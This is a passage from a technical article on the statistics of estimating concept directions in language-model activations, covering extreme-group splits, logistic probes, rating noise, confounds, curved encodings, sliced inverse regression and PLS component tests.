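where z is the cutoff in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there. A small f gives groups that lie far apart but contain few sentences. The best compromise is f = 0.27, which keeps 81%. Outer thirds keep 79%, while outer tenths keep only 62%, slightly less than a median split.

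The practice dates back to at least 1900, when Alfred Binet compared the five most and six least intelligent children in a class of 32, according to Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*. They trace the "twenty-seven per cent rule" to a derivation published in 1928. Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, calculate the efficiency for other distributions. If the scores are spread evenly over their range, comparing the top and bottom thirds is best and keeps 89% of the efficiency, against 75% for a median split. For the long-tailed Laplace distribution, comparing the top and bottom 18% is best and keeps 74%, against 49% for a median split. Gelman and Park suggest using the comparison to explain a regression to general readers, but advise against replacing the regression with it.

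Gary McClelland disputes their efficiencies in a message that Gelman (2015) published. He argues that grouping changes the spread of the outcome around the fitted values, so extreme groups do worse the more strongly the two variables are related. This matters for estimating the size of an effect, but not for estimating a direction under proportional encoding, because rating differences within a group then change only the length of the difference of means.

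The table uses the same 4,096 coordinates, 1,000 rated sentences and r = 10.

| Labels | Share of the sample kept (η) | Expected cosine | Angle from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 100% | 0.84 | 33° |
| Outer thirds, keeping their ratings | 98% | 0.84 | 33° |
| Outer 27%, as two groups | 81% | 0.81 | 35° |
| Outer thirds, as two groups | 79% | 0.81 | 36° |
| Median split | 64% | 0.78 | 39° |
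| Cut one standard deviation from the mean | 44% | 0.72 | 44° |

Dropping the middle third of the sentences barely reduces the accuracy of the estimate, since their ratings are close to average and get little weight. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from treating the remaining ratings within each group as equal. A researcher can therefore leave out ambiguous sentences and still use the ratings of the rest.

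Extreme groups increase statistical power when researchers collect outcomes only for people with extreme scores, but discarding the middle of data already collected gives no gain (Preacher, 2015, *Extreme Groups Designs*). The common recommendation to use extreme groups is therefore consistent with the table. Suppose a researcher rates 1,852 sentences but runs only the top and bottom 27%, 1,000 in all, through the model. The expected cosine is 0.89 with two groups and 0.90 with the actual ratings, about the same as running all 1,852. This design is better suited to psychology, where the first score often comes from a cheap questionnaire and the outcome is expensive to measure, than to activations, where human ratings usually cost more than running the model.

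Automatic scores are an exception. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrites a sentence to match a requested sentiment between −1 and 1, and compared it with activation steering, among other methods. For the steering baseline, they scored sentences with VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool, and formed 10,000 contrasting pairs per data set from sentences scoring above 0.9 or below −0.9. With millions of texts available, choosing the extremes is an easy way to get a strong contrast, although it can mislead if activations follow a curve.

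They then varied the steering strength with the requested sentiment. The correlation between requested and measured sentiment never exceeded 0.18, compared with 0.79 for the larger version of their own system on stories. They didn't test a direction fitted to the full range of scores, so the choice of sentences may not be the reason for the low correlation. The steered models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

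### Logistic probes on split scores

A logistic probe has to use scores split into two classes. A cut at 5 gives sentences rated 5.1 and 8.5 the same label and a sentence rated 4.9 the opposite one. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) illustrate this problem with four people placed along a scale in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*.

Training a logistic probe makes this worse. Each step of gradient descent changes w by a multiple of Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)·hᵢ, where yᵢ is the label, 0 or 1, and pᵢ is the probe's current predicted probability that the label is 1. If w starts at zero and the groups are equal in size, every pᵢ is ½ and the first step points along the difference of means. Once the probe classifies the extreme sentences confidently, yᵢ − pᵢ is close to zero for them, and the borderline sentences have most of the influence. The covariance direction instead weights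 each sentence by how far its rating is from the average. If the average is 5, the sentence rated 8.5 counts 35 times as much as the one rated 5.1.

*The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) gives a threshold of half as many coordinates as examples, above which a logistic probe can separate its training examples perfectly. For 1,000 sentences, the threshold is 500 coordinates. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on 100 images each. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, but accuracy on new images averaged 81%.

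When the classes are separable, the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling a w that separates them brings every predicted probability closer to its label. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction converges to the one with the maximum margin, which depends only on the examples at the edge of the gap between the classes. This happens because a correctly classified example contributes roughly e^(−x) to the loss, where x is w·h with its sign chosen so that x is positive when the classification is correct. As w grows, the examples with the smallest x dominate the sum.

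The probe's direction approaches its limit very slowly. Its distance from the limit generally shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Soudry and colleagues add that other training algorithms, such as Adam, can have a different limit. Two unpenalised probes with perfect training accuracy may therefore point in different directions only because they were trained with different algorithms or stopped at different times.

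In the example with 4,096 coordinates, large-sample formulas for Gaussian data give the maximum-margin direction an expected cosine with v of about 0.5 after a median split, compared with 0.78 for the difference of means on the same labels. The noise is equal in every coordinate, so the pattern and the filter are the same direction and the whole gap is estimation error. The maximum-margin direction does worse because it fits every label exactly, which means fitting the noise too. Least squares has the same problem without the split. The shortest w that reproduces all 1,000 original ratings has an expected cosine of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the covariance direction. A heavy ridge penalty or early stopping keeps a logistic probe closer to the difference of means.

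With enough coordinates, logistic and least-squares probes can give the same direction. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that, for Gaussian data, every training example lies on the margin once there are enough coordinates. The maximum-margin direction is then identical to the minimum-norm least-squares solution for the two-valued labels.

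### Rating noise

Human ratings contain errors. Write the observed rating as s + x, where x is the error. Its covariance with the activations is

Cov(h, s + x) = σ²·v + Cov(e, x)

If the error is independent of everything else about the sentence, the last term is zero and the covariance direction still points along v, but the estimate is less precise. In the cosine formula, η becomes σ²/(σ² + σₓ²), where σₓ² is the variance of the error. Psychologists call this ratio the reliability of the rating. A reliability of 0.80 gives an expected cosine of 0.81, about the same as comparing the outer thirds of error-free ratings. For normal variables, the factors by which error and splitting reduce η multiply, so a median split of the same ratings gives 0.74.

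Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability, but rating more sentences helps more if ratings are the main expense. Suppose one rater's error has the same variance as the true scores. Four ratings each for 1,000 sentences are then equivalent to 800 perfectly rated sentences. Spreading the same 4,000 ratings over 4,000 sentences is equivalent to 2,000 perfectly rated sentences, and raises the expected cosine from 0.81 to 0.91.

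Preacher and colleagues find that extreme scores are usually less reliable than scores near the middle, although some researchers use extreme groups because they expect the opposite. For a typical 15-item questionnaire, they calculate a reliability of 0.42 within the middle half of the population and 0.35 within each outer quarter. Extreme scores also tend to move back toward the average when people repeat the test. For a concept direction, this shortens the difference between the group means without changing its direction, provided the errors are independent.

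Errors that depend on the sentence are more serious. If raters mark down clumsy grammar, and the activations represent grammar, Cov(e, x) is not zero and the estimate shifts toward the grammar direction. Automatic scores are especially likely to cause this because the tool repeats the same kind of mistake. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that VADER is less sensitive to sentiment that is implicit or depends on context. A direction fitted to its scores may therefore partly represent obviously positive words, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

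### Skewed scores

The derivation of c = σ²·v doesn't assume a symmetrical distribution, so skew doesn't bias the covariance direction under proportional encoding. But skew does make the estimate depend more on fewer sentences. If scores follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long upper tail, the top 5% supply half of the sum of squared deviations from the mean. In a set of 1,000 sentences, that is 50 sentences, and if they happen to share a topic, the estimated direction will partly reflect that topic.

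Splitting skewed scores at the median is costly too. For exponential scores it keeps 48% of the information. A cut that separates the top 20% from the rest does better, at 65%. Replacing the scores with their ranks keeps 75% and limits the influence of the tail. (For normal scores, ranks keep 95%.)

A fixed cutoff on a skewed scale can leave one group nearly empty. In the collection of short stories that Masoudian and colleagues used for training, 54% counted as positive and 0.3% as negative. The variance of a difference of means is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes, so when the sizes are very unequal it depends mostly on the smaller group. Ten negative and 10,000 positive sentences give about as precise an estimate as 20 of each. Forming thousands of pairs doesn't help if the same few negative sentences appear in many of them.

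### Properties correlated with the score

As with sentence length earlier, any property that tends to accompany pleasantness turns the estimate toward its own direction. Suppose that each sentence also has a score t for arousal, meaning how calm or excited it is, and that arousal has its own direction u:

h = m + s·v + t·u + e

The covariance of the activations with pleasantness is then

c_s = σ_s²·v + Cov(s, t)·u

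The second term, the leak, is larger when the two scores are more strongly correlated and when arousal moves the activations further. If both scores have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5, and u is perpendicular to v and equally long, then c_s = v + 0.5·u, which is 27 degrees from v. If u is twice as long as v, the angle is 45 degrees. Comparing only the sentences with the highest and lowest pleasantness ratings doesn't solve this, because those two groups also tend to differ more in arousal.

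A researcher who has both scores can remove the leak. The covariance with arousal is c_t = Cov(s, t)·v + σ_t²·u, so there are two equations in the two unknown directions. With both variances equal to 1 and a correlation of ρ, the solution for v is

v = (c_s − ρ·c_t)/(1 − ρ²)

This is the same as regressing each activation coordinate on both scores at once and keeping the coefficients for pleasantness. Another way to get it is to predict pleasantness from arousal, subtract the prediction, and take the covariance of the activations with the remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with arousal, so u drops out.

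The adjustment makes the estimate noisier, because only the part of pleasantness that arousal doesn't predict still counts. In the cosine formula, η becomes 1 − ρ², or 0.75 when ρ = 0.5. With u perpendicular to v and equally long, the expected cosines in the standard example are:

| Sentences | Pleasantness only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

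With fewer than about 550 sentences, the extra noise outweighs the leak, so the unadjusted direction is closer to v. With more data, the adjusted estimate keeps improving, while the unadjusted one can't rise above 0.89.

Splitting both scores before the regression brings some of the leak back. In a demonstration by MacCallum and colleagues, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated predictors. An ordinary regression gave the other predictor a coefficient of zero, but splitting both at the median made its effect statistically significant. In the message that Gelman published, McClelland calculates that median splits reduce a correlation of 0.5 between two normal scores to 0.33, and that each estimated effect becomes a mixture of the two true effects in proportions of 5 to 1. For activations, the estimate would then point along 5v + u, which is 11 degrees from v in the example. An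 inaccurate arousal score has a similar effect, because the regression can remove only the part of arousal that the score captures.

Regression can't remove the influence of properties that nobody has scored, and a direction that predicts the labels well may still reflect them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on an image network. For each concept, such as horse, they trained a probe and collected horse-free images that it wrongly classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second probe to detect those images, using no images of horses. On the original task, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones, and the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62. Some of that similarity is expected, because the first probe's errors determined the second probe's training images. Even so, probes trained without images of a concept could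 detect it almost as well as ordinary probes, presumably by using features that often accompany the concept in photographs.

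## What the methods return when activations do not move in proportion to the score

Under proportional encoding, activations move along one straight line, in equal steps, as the score rises. Without those two requirements the model becomes

h = g(s) + e

where g(s) is the average activation of sentences with score s, and the noise e still averages zero at every score. As s goes from 1 to 9, g(s) traces a path through activation space, which Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, calls the inverse regression curve. Proportional encoding is the case g(s) = m + s·v. On any other path, each method still returns one direction and gives no warning. If the path is straight, that direction is still the right one. If the path bends, there is no single right direction, and different methods return different averages.

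### Straight paths with uneven steps

Suppose that g(s) = m + f(s)·v, where f might be a logarithm, a curve that levels off, or a jump at some threshold. The covariance direction is then

c = Cov(f(s), s)·v

If f rises somewhere and never falls, this covariance is positive and c points along v. The difference of means is v times the gap between the two groups' average values of f, so it also points along v. Least squares returns the same filter as before, N⁻¹v, because Σ is still a multiple of vvᵀ plus N.

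Equal steps along the line, however, no longer correspond to equal differences in score. If f is the logarithm of the rating, moving from 1 to 2 shifts the average activation almost six times as far as moving from 8 to 9. Adding the vector that takes the average activation for a rating of 1 to the average for 2 would also take the average for 4 to the average for 8, so the same steering strength changes the rating by different amounts depending on where it starts.

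A linear probe can reach a fairly high R² even when activations do not move in proportion to the score, or do not encode degrees at all. With ratings spread evenly from 1 to 9 and no noise, a logarithmic encoding gives an R² of 0.93. An encoding of only whether the rating is above or below 5 gives 0.75, which is higher than any value Lenartowicz and Plisiecki obtained for rated words.

The effect is larger for quantities that span several orders of magnitude. If towns have populations from 1,000 to 10 million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the network encodes the logarithm, raw populations give an R² of at most 0.51. The direction is still right on average, but the estimate is less precise because η in the cosine formula becomes the squared correlation between the labels and f(s). Using raw populations reduces precision about as much as discarding half of the towns, and taking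 logarithms first avoids this loss.

### Why linear probes tolerate uneven steps

Statisticians have studied this problem in reverse, asking what a linear regression finds when the score is a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose the score is an unknown function F of one projection of the activation, β·h, plus noise. As Li recounts, Brillinger showed in 1977 and 1983 that least squares still finds the direction of β if the distribution of h meets a certain condition.

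By Stein's lemma, the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a smooth function of it equals the variable's variance times the function's average slope. *Deep Learning Partial Least Squares* (2021) applies this to Gaussian activations to get Cov(h, s) = k·Σβ, where k is the average slope of F. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives k·β, a multiple of β. The argument fails if k is zero, as it is when F is a symmetric U-shaped function.

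Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the result to logistic regression and to regressions that resist outliers. They need three conditions:

- The loss is a convex function of the prediction a + w·h.
- The expected loss has a minimum.
- For every direction b, the average of b·h among inputs with the same β·h is a linear function of β·h.

The last condition holds for Gaussian inputs and for any other distribution whose contours are ellipsoids. The proof extends the earlier argument about logistic probes on Gaussian data to any convex loss.

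The filter is the direction that can still be recovered. *Gaussian Regularized Sliced Inverse Regression* (Bernard-Michel, Gardes and Girard, 2011) studies a straight path with arbitrary spacing and Gaussian noise that has the same covariance matrix at every score. In this model the average activations lie along v, but all the information about the score is in the projection onto N⁻¹v. The model also satisfies Li and Duan's last condition, whatever the spacing and however skewed the scores. With unlimited data, a logistic probe would therefore find N⁻¹v wherever the researcher cut the ratings, even if the ratings were not Gaussian.

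Real activations may not meet the condition. *Sliced Inverse Regression for CDR Space Estimation* (Zhu, Miao and Peng, 2006) cites a proof that it holds approximately when the number of coordinates is very large, and notes that it can fail when the number is small or moderate. It holds approximately in high dimensions because most projections of a high-dimensional cloud of points look roughly Gaussian. But a researcher doesn't pick directions at random, and activations from a collection that mixes film reviews with news reports may form two separate clusters. Li advises removing outliers and separating clusters before the analysis. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) derives a limit on how far least squares can go wrong.

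An unpenalised logistic probe also violates the second condition whenever the classes are separable. And the theory assumes that a single projection carries the information about the score, which is generally false when the activations follow a bent path.

### Bent paths

On a bent path, c is an average of the directions in which the path runs. Regressing one activation coordinate on the score gives a slope, and a theorem that Yitzhaki published in 1996 expresses this slope as a weighted average of the curve's local slopes. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, gives the weights. Applied to every coordinate at once, the theorem says

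c/σ² = ∫ g′(s)·w(s) ds,  w(s) = P(t > s)·(E[t | t > s] − s̄)/σ²

where g′(s) is the direction and speed of the path at score s, and t is the score of a randomly chosen sentence. The weights add up to 1, peak at the average score and fall to zero at both ends of the scale. For ratings spread evenly from 1 to 9, the stretch from 3 to 7 gets 69% of the weight.

This is consistent with the earlier result that sentences with extreme ratings count most. A very pleasant sentence counts heavily, but its distance from the average activation covers the whole path between the two. Every sentence rated above 7 therefore contributes information about the stretch from 5 to 7, while only a few contribute any about the stretch from 8 to 9.

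If the scores are Gaussian, w(s) is the bell curve itself, and Stein's lemma gives

c = σ²·E[g′(s)]

so c is the average slope over the sentences in the collection. *Average Treatment Effect Estimation with Non-binary Instrumental Variables* (2025) states that this equality holds for all smooth functions only if the variable is Gaussian.

Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024) prove in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* that the weights are never negative, even for curves with kinks and jumps. A coordinate that rises along the whole scale therefore gets a positive entry in c. Adding squares or cubes of the score to the regression can make some weights negative unless the added terms describe the curve correctly, and the estimated effect can then have the wrong sign.

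Regressing on both pleasantness and arousal, the earlier remedy for the leak from arousal, is also less dependable here. Kunievsky shows that the coefficient for pleasantness is a weighted average of slopes if the average pleasantness at each level of arousal is a linear function of arousal. Otherwise the coefficient can contain an extra bias, even if the activations move in proportion to arousal.

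The direction depends on the scores because the weights do. If s is measured from its average and the path is g(s) = m + s·v + s²·u, then c = σ²·v + E[s³]·u. The estimate points along v when the scores are distributed symmetrically, but skewed scores add a component along u. Two researchers using the same network and different sentences could therefore get different directions, even with unlimited data and no mistakes.

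The difference of means joins the average activation of the low-score group to that of the high-score group, and both averages generally lie on the inside of the bend. It is also a weighted average of slopes, with weights that depend on how the scores are split into groups. If the scores are evenly spread and split at the median, the weights rise linearly up to the median and fall linearly after it. Comparing the top and bottom thirds instead gives every part of the middle third the same weight. The choice of split can therefore change the direction when the path is bent, whereas under proportional encoding it affects only the precision of the estimate.

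The slopes can also cancel. Suppose that a network represents how emotionally intense a sentence is, so that very pleasant and very unpleasant sentences both move the activation along u:

g(s) = m + (s − 5)²·u

If the ratings are symmetrical around 5, c and the difference between the upper and lower halves are both zero. Any direction the methods return from a real sample then reflects noise or a correlated property. Comparing sentences rated near 5 with those at both ends would recover u.

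### Half a circle and a full circle

Let the ratings be spread evenly from 1 to 9 and let the path be a semicircle of radius r, with the average activation for a rating of 1 at one end, 9 at the other and 5 at the top. The angle travelled, θ, goes from 0 to π, and

g = (−r·cos θ, r·sin θ)

The second coordinate rises and falls symmetrically, so its covariance with the rating is zero, and c points along the first axis, parallel to the line between the two ends. Without noise, the best linear prediction has

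R² = (2/π)² / (½ · π²/12) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

A researcher who looked only at this figure would conclude that the encoding is proportional. The probe's errors are small but systematic, with predictions of about 1.8 for sentences rated 1 and 8.2 for sentences rated 9.

Steering by adding c to the activation of a sentence rated 5 follows the path at first, but at either end of the scale the path runs at right angles to c. A straight line from the average activation for rating 1 to the average for rating 9 passes through the centre of the circle, which is at distance r from every point on the arc. Typical sentences 2.7 rating points apart are also separated by r, and no rating has its average activation at the centre. Whether this harms the output depends on how later layers respond to that plane, which we can't determine from the geometry alone.

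With a median split, the difference of means has the same direction as c, because the semicircle is symmetrical. With a cut at 7, it is 16 degrees from c, because the high group is a short arc near one end and the low group is the rest of the semicircle.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated steering on curved data of this kind. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions with a random linear map, and increased the curvature by shrinking the radius. They then moved points from one class toward the other, either along the difference of means or along a curved route fitted with a polynomial version of principal component analysis. At high curvature, points on the curved route ended nearer the centre of the target class and strayed about a third as far from the local surface as those on the straight route. The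 simulation had very little noise, which favours the curved method because it has to learn the surface from examples. Raval and colleagues also report curvature in trained language models. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) suggests that steering is unreliable where a straight direction approximates a behaviour poorly.

When activations lie on a full circle, the two ends of the scale meet. For example, 23:59 and 00:01 are almost the same time of day but have scores nearly 24 hours apart. With times spread evenly over the day, the probe's R² falls to 6/π², or about 0.61. Its errors are largest around midnight, where it predicts noon.

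The direction also depends on where the scale starts. If the day starts at midnight, c points from 6:00 to 18:00. If the same times are counted from 6:00, c points from noon to midnight, at right angles to the first direction, although neither the network nor the sentences have changed. This happens because the weights peak at the middle of the scale, so c points the way the path runs at the point opposite the start. Extreme groups are a bad choice here because the earliest and latest tenths of the day lie next to each other on the circle.

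Replacing the time with two labels, its sine and its cosine, solves the problem. Both coordinates are exactly linear in these labels, so regressing the activations on them gives two directions that span the plane of the circle, whichever hour counts as the start of the day. *Fisher Lecture* (Cook, 2007) lists sines and cosines, along with polynomials and step functions, as ways to describe a path of unknown shape.

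### Averaging within score bands

Step functions lead to the simplest method that makes no assumption about the shape of the path. Sliced inverse regression, which Li introduced, works as follows:

1. Standardise the activations by subtracting their mean and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
2. Divide the scores into bands, preferably with about equally many sentences in each.
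3. Average the standardised activations within each band.
4. Find the principal components of these averages, weighting each band by its size.
5. Multiply the leading components by Σ^(−1/2) to return to the original coordinates.

The averages in the third step roughly trace the path, and the principal components are the directions in which the path extends. A straight path has one component, even if its steps are uneven, and a semicircle has two. In the original coordinates, the second component accounts for 16% of the variance along the semicircle.

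The number of bands matters little. In Li's simulations with 400 data points and two true directions, 5, 10 and 20 bands gave similar results. Noise mattered much more. When it doubled in one model, the squared correlation between the second estimated projection and the true ones fell from 0.83–0.89 to 0.51–0.56, although the squared correlation for the first stayed near 0.9.

The method returns filters because it multiplies by Σ^(−1/2). Bernard-Michel and colleagues show that it estimates N⁻¹v on a straight path with Gaussian noise. A researcher who wants the pattern can leave out the first and last steps and take the principal components of the raw band averages, which lie along v. This also avoids inverting Σ, which is impossible with 5,120 coordinates and 1,000 sentences. For researchers who want the filter, Bernard-Michel and colleagues describe several workarounds, including a ridge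 penalty.

Band averages detect the U-shaped path that covariance misses, because the average activation moves along u and back. They fail in the reverse case, where the score is a U-shaped function of the activations. Suppose the score is emotional intensity and the activations encode pleasantness. The most intense sentences include both very pleasant and very unpleasant ones, whose activations cancel when averaged. Every band then has the same average, although the spread along v grows with the score.

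In *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, a published comment on Li's article, Cook and Weisberg (1991) proposed comparing the variances within bands instead, a method they call sliced average variance estimation. In their test, they computed the score by projecting two Gaussian inputs onto one direction, adding an adjustable shift, and squaring the result. With no shift, the relation was a symmetrical U. From 120 data points, the sliced inverse regression estimate was 88 degrees from the right direction, while theirs was within 1 degree. With a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, sliced inverse regression came within 13 degrees, so it failed only when the relation was almost perfectly symmetrical.

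### Practical checks

The table compares the encodings discussed so far, assuming evenly spread scores and no noise. The third column gives the cosine between the covariance direction from the lower half of the scale and the one from the upper half.

| Encoding | Best linear R² | Cosine between halves | Components of the band averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic, ratings 1 to 9 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
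| Jump at the midpoint | 0.75 | undefined | 1 |
| Semicircle | 0.99 | 0 | 2 |
| Full circle | 0.61 | −1 | 2 |
| U-shape around the midpoint | 0.00 | −1 | 1 |

Plotting the band averages is the most informative check. Cook recommends plotting each input against the label, which he considers practical for up to about 25 inputs. With thousands of coordinates, one can instead plot the projection of the band averages onto c. This plot will show a logarithm or a jump, but a semicircle will look like a straight path that levels off at both ends, because its bend is at right angles to c. To show the bend, the plot needs a second axis for the next component of the band averages.

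That second axis can easily be spurious. In the earlier standard example with 4,096 coordinates, the noise in an average of 100 sentences has a squared length about four times the variance that the score produces along the path, so the principal components of ten such averages will partly follow the noise. Finding the components with half of the sentences and plotting the band averages of the other half is safer. Cook and Weisberg suggest testing whether a component is real by shuffling the scores many times and counting how often the shuffled data give an equally strong one.

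Average activation can rise smoothly with the rating even when the activations for individual sentences jump. If the activation jumps at a rating of 4 for some sentences and 6 for others, the averages will rise gradually. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller point out this smoothing effect in economic data.

Fitting a direction separately to each half of the scale gives two perpendicular directions for the semicircle, even though its R² is almost perfect. With real data, the cosine between the two directions needs a benchmark, because each half has fewer sentences and a narrower range of scores, which lowers the cosine. In the standard example with evenly spread scores, the expected cosine is only 0.23 even if activations move exactly in proportion to the score.

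One way to correct for this is to randomly split the sentences in each half into two sets and compute a covariance vector from each. Because the errors in these two vectors are independent, their dot product estimates the squared length of that half's true vector. Dividing the dot product of the lower and upper halves' vectors by the square root of the product of the two estimated squared lengths gives a cosine corrected for noise.

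A corrected cosine well below 1 shows that the average activation changes direction, but the cause may be the choice of sentences. If the unpleasant sentences are mostly about illness and the pleasant ones about holidays, the two halves may differ by topic. A cosine near 1 does not show whether the steps are equal in size. To check this, one can compare the lengths of c/σ² in the two halves, which are equal if the steps are equal.

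*Shrinkage for Extreme Partial Least-Squares* (2024) describes a related method that uses only cases whose label exceeds a high threshold. It assumes that activations move along a straight path, though not necessarily in equal steps, and finds the direction that has the greatest covariance with the label among those cases. This makes sense if the signal at extreme labels is much larger than the noise. On a bent path, the method would return the direction near the top of the scale, which might suit someone who wants to steer already pleasant sentences to be more pleasant.

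If replacing the scores with their logarithms or ranks raises the held-out R², equal steps in the original score probably corresponded to unequal steps in the activations. An increasing transformation changes only the precision of the estimated direction if the path is straight, but it can change the direction itself if the path is bent, because it shifts weight from one part of the path to another. A change in direction larger than sampling error therefore suggests a bend. This test misses the semicircle if the transformation treats both ends of the scale alike, and no increasing transformation can straighten that path.

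**Adding components.** Chemists often check a PLS model for nonlinearity by plotting the label residuals against the projections, one component at a time. These plots can reveal a curve along the directions PLS has found. *Analysis of Local Samples of Paracetamol at Bamako by Reflectance Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (2025) did this for three components, found signs of nonlinearity, and still used PLS.

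An improvement in R² from a second component is harder to interpret, because R² alone can't show whether the component corrected for a curved path or cancelled noise on a straight one. Let s run evenly from −1 to 1, and suppose that the first activation coordinate is s + s² and the second is s². One component gives an R² of 0.79, and adding a second subtracts the s² and raises R² to 1. In the earlier example with two coordinates, a second component also raised R², but it did so by cancelling noise, and the path was straight.

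A lack of improvement does not rule out a bend either. On the semicircle and the full circle, with equal noise in all directions, c is an eigenvector of Σ, so the covariances left after the first component are zero and PLS never finds the second axis of the plane, however many components it uses. The principal components of the band averages do find it, because they capture changes in the average activation even in directions that have no covariance with the score.

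## Simulations in which the true direction is known

If a second PLS component raises R² on real activations, nobody can check whether it reflects another property, a bend in the path or correlated noise, but simulated data allow this check. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki used two kinds of 300-coordinate vectors, one made of independent Gaussian numbers and the other real static word vectors from GloVe, whose coordinates are correlated. They left the vectors unchanged and generated a score for each by projecting it onto one or more planted directions, adding up the projections with chosen weights, and adding noise.

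This reverses proportional encoding, in which the score shifts the activation. Here the score depends on the vector:

s = β·h + noise

With unlimited data, least squares would find β, so the planted direction is a filter. The pattern is Σβ, which points the same way as β for the independent Gaussian vectors but generally not for the word vectors. The Gaussian results therefore apply to finding either the filter or the pattern, while the word-vector results apply only to finding the filter.

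### One score identifies one direction

One simulation used 4,000 vectors with two or three planted directions. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki used principal cosines to compare the space spanned by the PLS components with the space spanned by the planted directions. The largest principal cosine is the cosine of the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each space. Each later one is the cosine for the closest pair at right angles to those already counted.

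When the planted signal explained 70% of the variance in the scores, the largest cosine was 0.98 for the Gaussian vectors and 0.86 to 0.91 for the word vectors. The other cosines were between 0.02 and 0.12, about what random directions in 300 dimensions would give. A stronger signal raised only the largest cosine.

More data would not help, because the scores don't contain the missing information. In the version with three planted directions, the weights were 1, 0.7 and 0.5, so the scores were

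s = w₁·h + 0.7·w₂·h + 0.5·w₃·h + noise = (w₁ + 0.7·w₂ + 0.5·w₃)·h + noise

Planting the single vector in brackets would have produced the same scores, so no method that uses only the vectors and one linear score can tell whether one direction or three were planted. A largest cosine of 0.98 also doesn't mean that PLS found w₁. If the three planted directions are perpendicular, the combined direction has cosines of 0.76, 0.53 and 0.38 with them. To separate the directions, a researcher needs a score for each property, such as separate ratings of pleasantness and arousal.

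The simulation mentioned at the start, in which a second component missed the second planted direction (absolute cosine 0.04 to 0.29), had the same limitation. The missed direction was a suppressor, so its projection was subtracted from the score, and the scores identify only the weighted difference between the main direction and the suppressor. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0 to 0.9 across versions, and PLS did not recover the suppressor in any of them. Even at a cosine of 0, where the directions share nothing that could be suppressed, the second component predicted the score about as well as at higher cosines and was significant in over 90% of runs, so a significant second component is not evidence of a suppressor.

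When the relation is nonlinear, the scores contain information about other directions that PLS can't use. In another simulation, the score included the product of two projections, (w₁·h)(w₂·h). For Gaussian vectors, such a product has no covariance with any coordinate, and the second component's cosine with w₂ was 0.05, no better than chance. When Lenartowicz and Plisiecki added the product as an extra coordinate, one PLS component put most of its weight on it, with a cosine of 0.79. This works only if the researcher already knows which product to add. Comparing variances within score bands, as Cook and Weisberg proposed, could in principle find w₂ without that knowledge.

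### Choosing the number of components

A common rule is to use the smallest number of components whose cross-validated R² is within one standard error of the best. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki applied this rule to data with a single planted direction that explained 70% of the variance in the scores. It most often gave two components for the Gaussian vectors and five or six for the word vectors.

The extra components did improve predictions. With the word vectors, the second component raised cross-validated R² by about 0.15, because the first gives the covariance direction, which differed from the filter's direction. In the earlier simulation with three planted directions, the cosine between the one-component coefficients and the least-squares coefficients was about 0.69, and it rose to at least 0.98 by the tenth component. Even independent Gaussian coordinates are slightly correlated by chance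 in a finite sample, and a second component that corrected for this raised R² by about 0.07.

The number of components that predicts best therefore depends on the correlations between coordinates as well as on the score. It is not an estimate of how many properties the network represents. This also affects how to interpret the component counts that researchers report for language models. In their software documentation, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki once recommended their own significance tests for choosing this number, but they now withdraw that advice.

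### Testing whether a component predicts

Their fast test works as follows:

1. Split the examples randomly into two halves.
2. Fit one PLS component on one half, use it to predict the scores in the other half, and compute the correlation r between predicted and actual scores.
3. Convert r to z = arctanh(r), which is closer to normally distributed.
4. Repeat with new random splits, typically 50 in all.
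5. Divide the average z by its estimated standard error and compare the result with a t distribution.

An ordinary t-test underestimates the standard error here because it treats the results of the 50 splits as independent, even though the splits reuse the same examples. In simulations with no relation between vectors and scores, the test gave a significant result at the 5% level about 40% of the time. A correction that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003 replaces the factor √(1/J) in the standard error with √(1/J + n₂/n₁), where J is the number of splits and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and held-out sets. With 50 splits into equal halves, this makes the standard error about seven times larger.

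The correction is approximate. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend it when there are at least 25 examples and the stable rank of the standardised data is at least 3. The stable rank is 1 divided by the share of variance along the first principal component. The word vectors had a stable rank of about 17 in samples of 40, compared with 1.4 for the highly correlated gasoline spectra.

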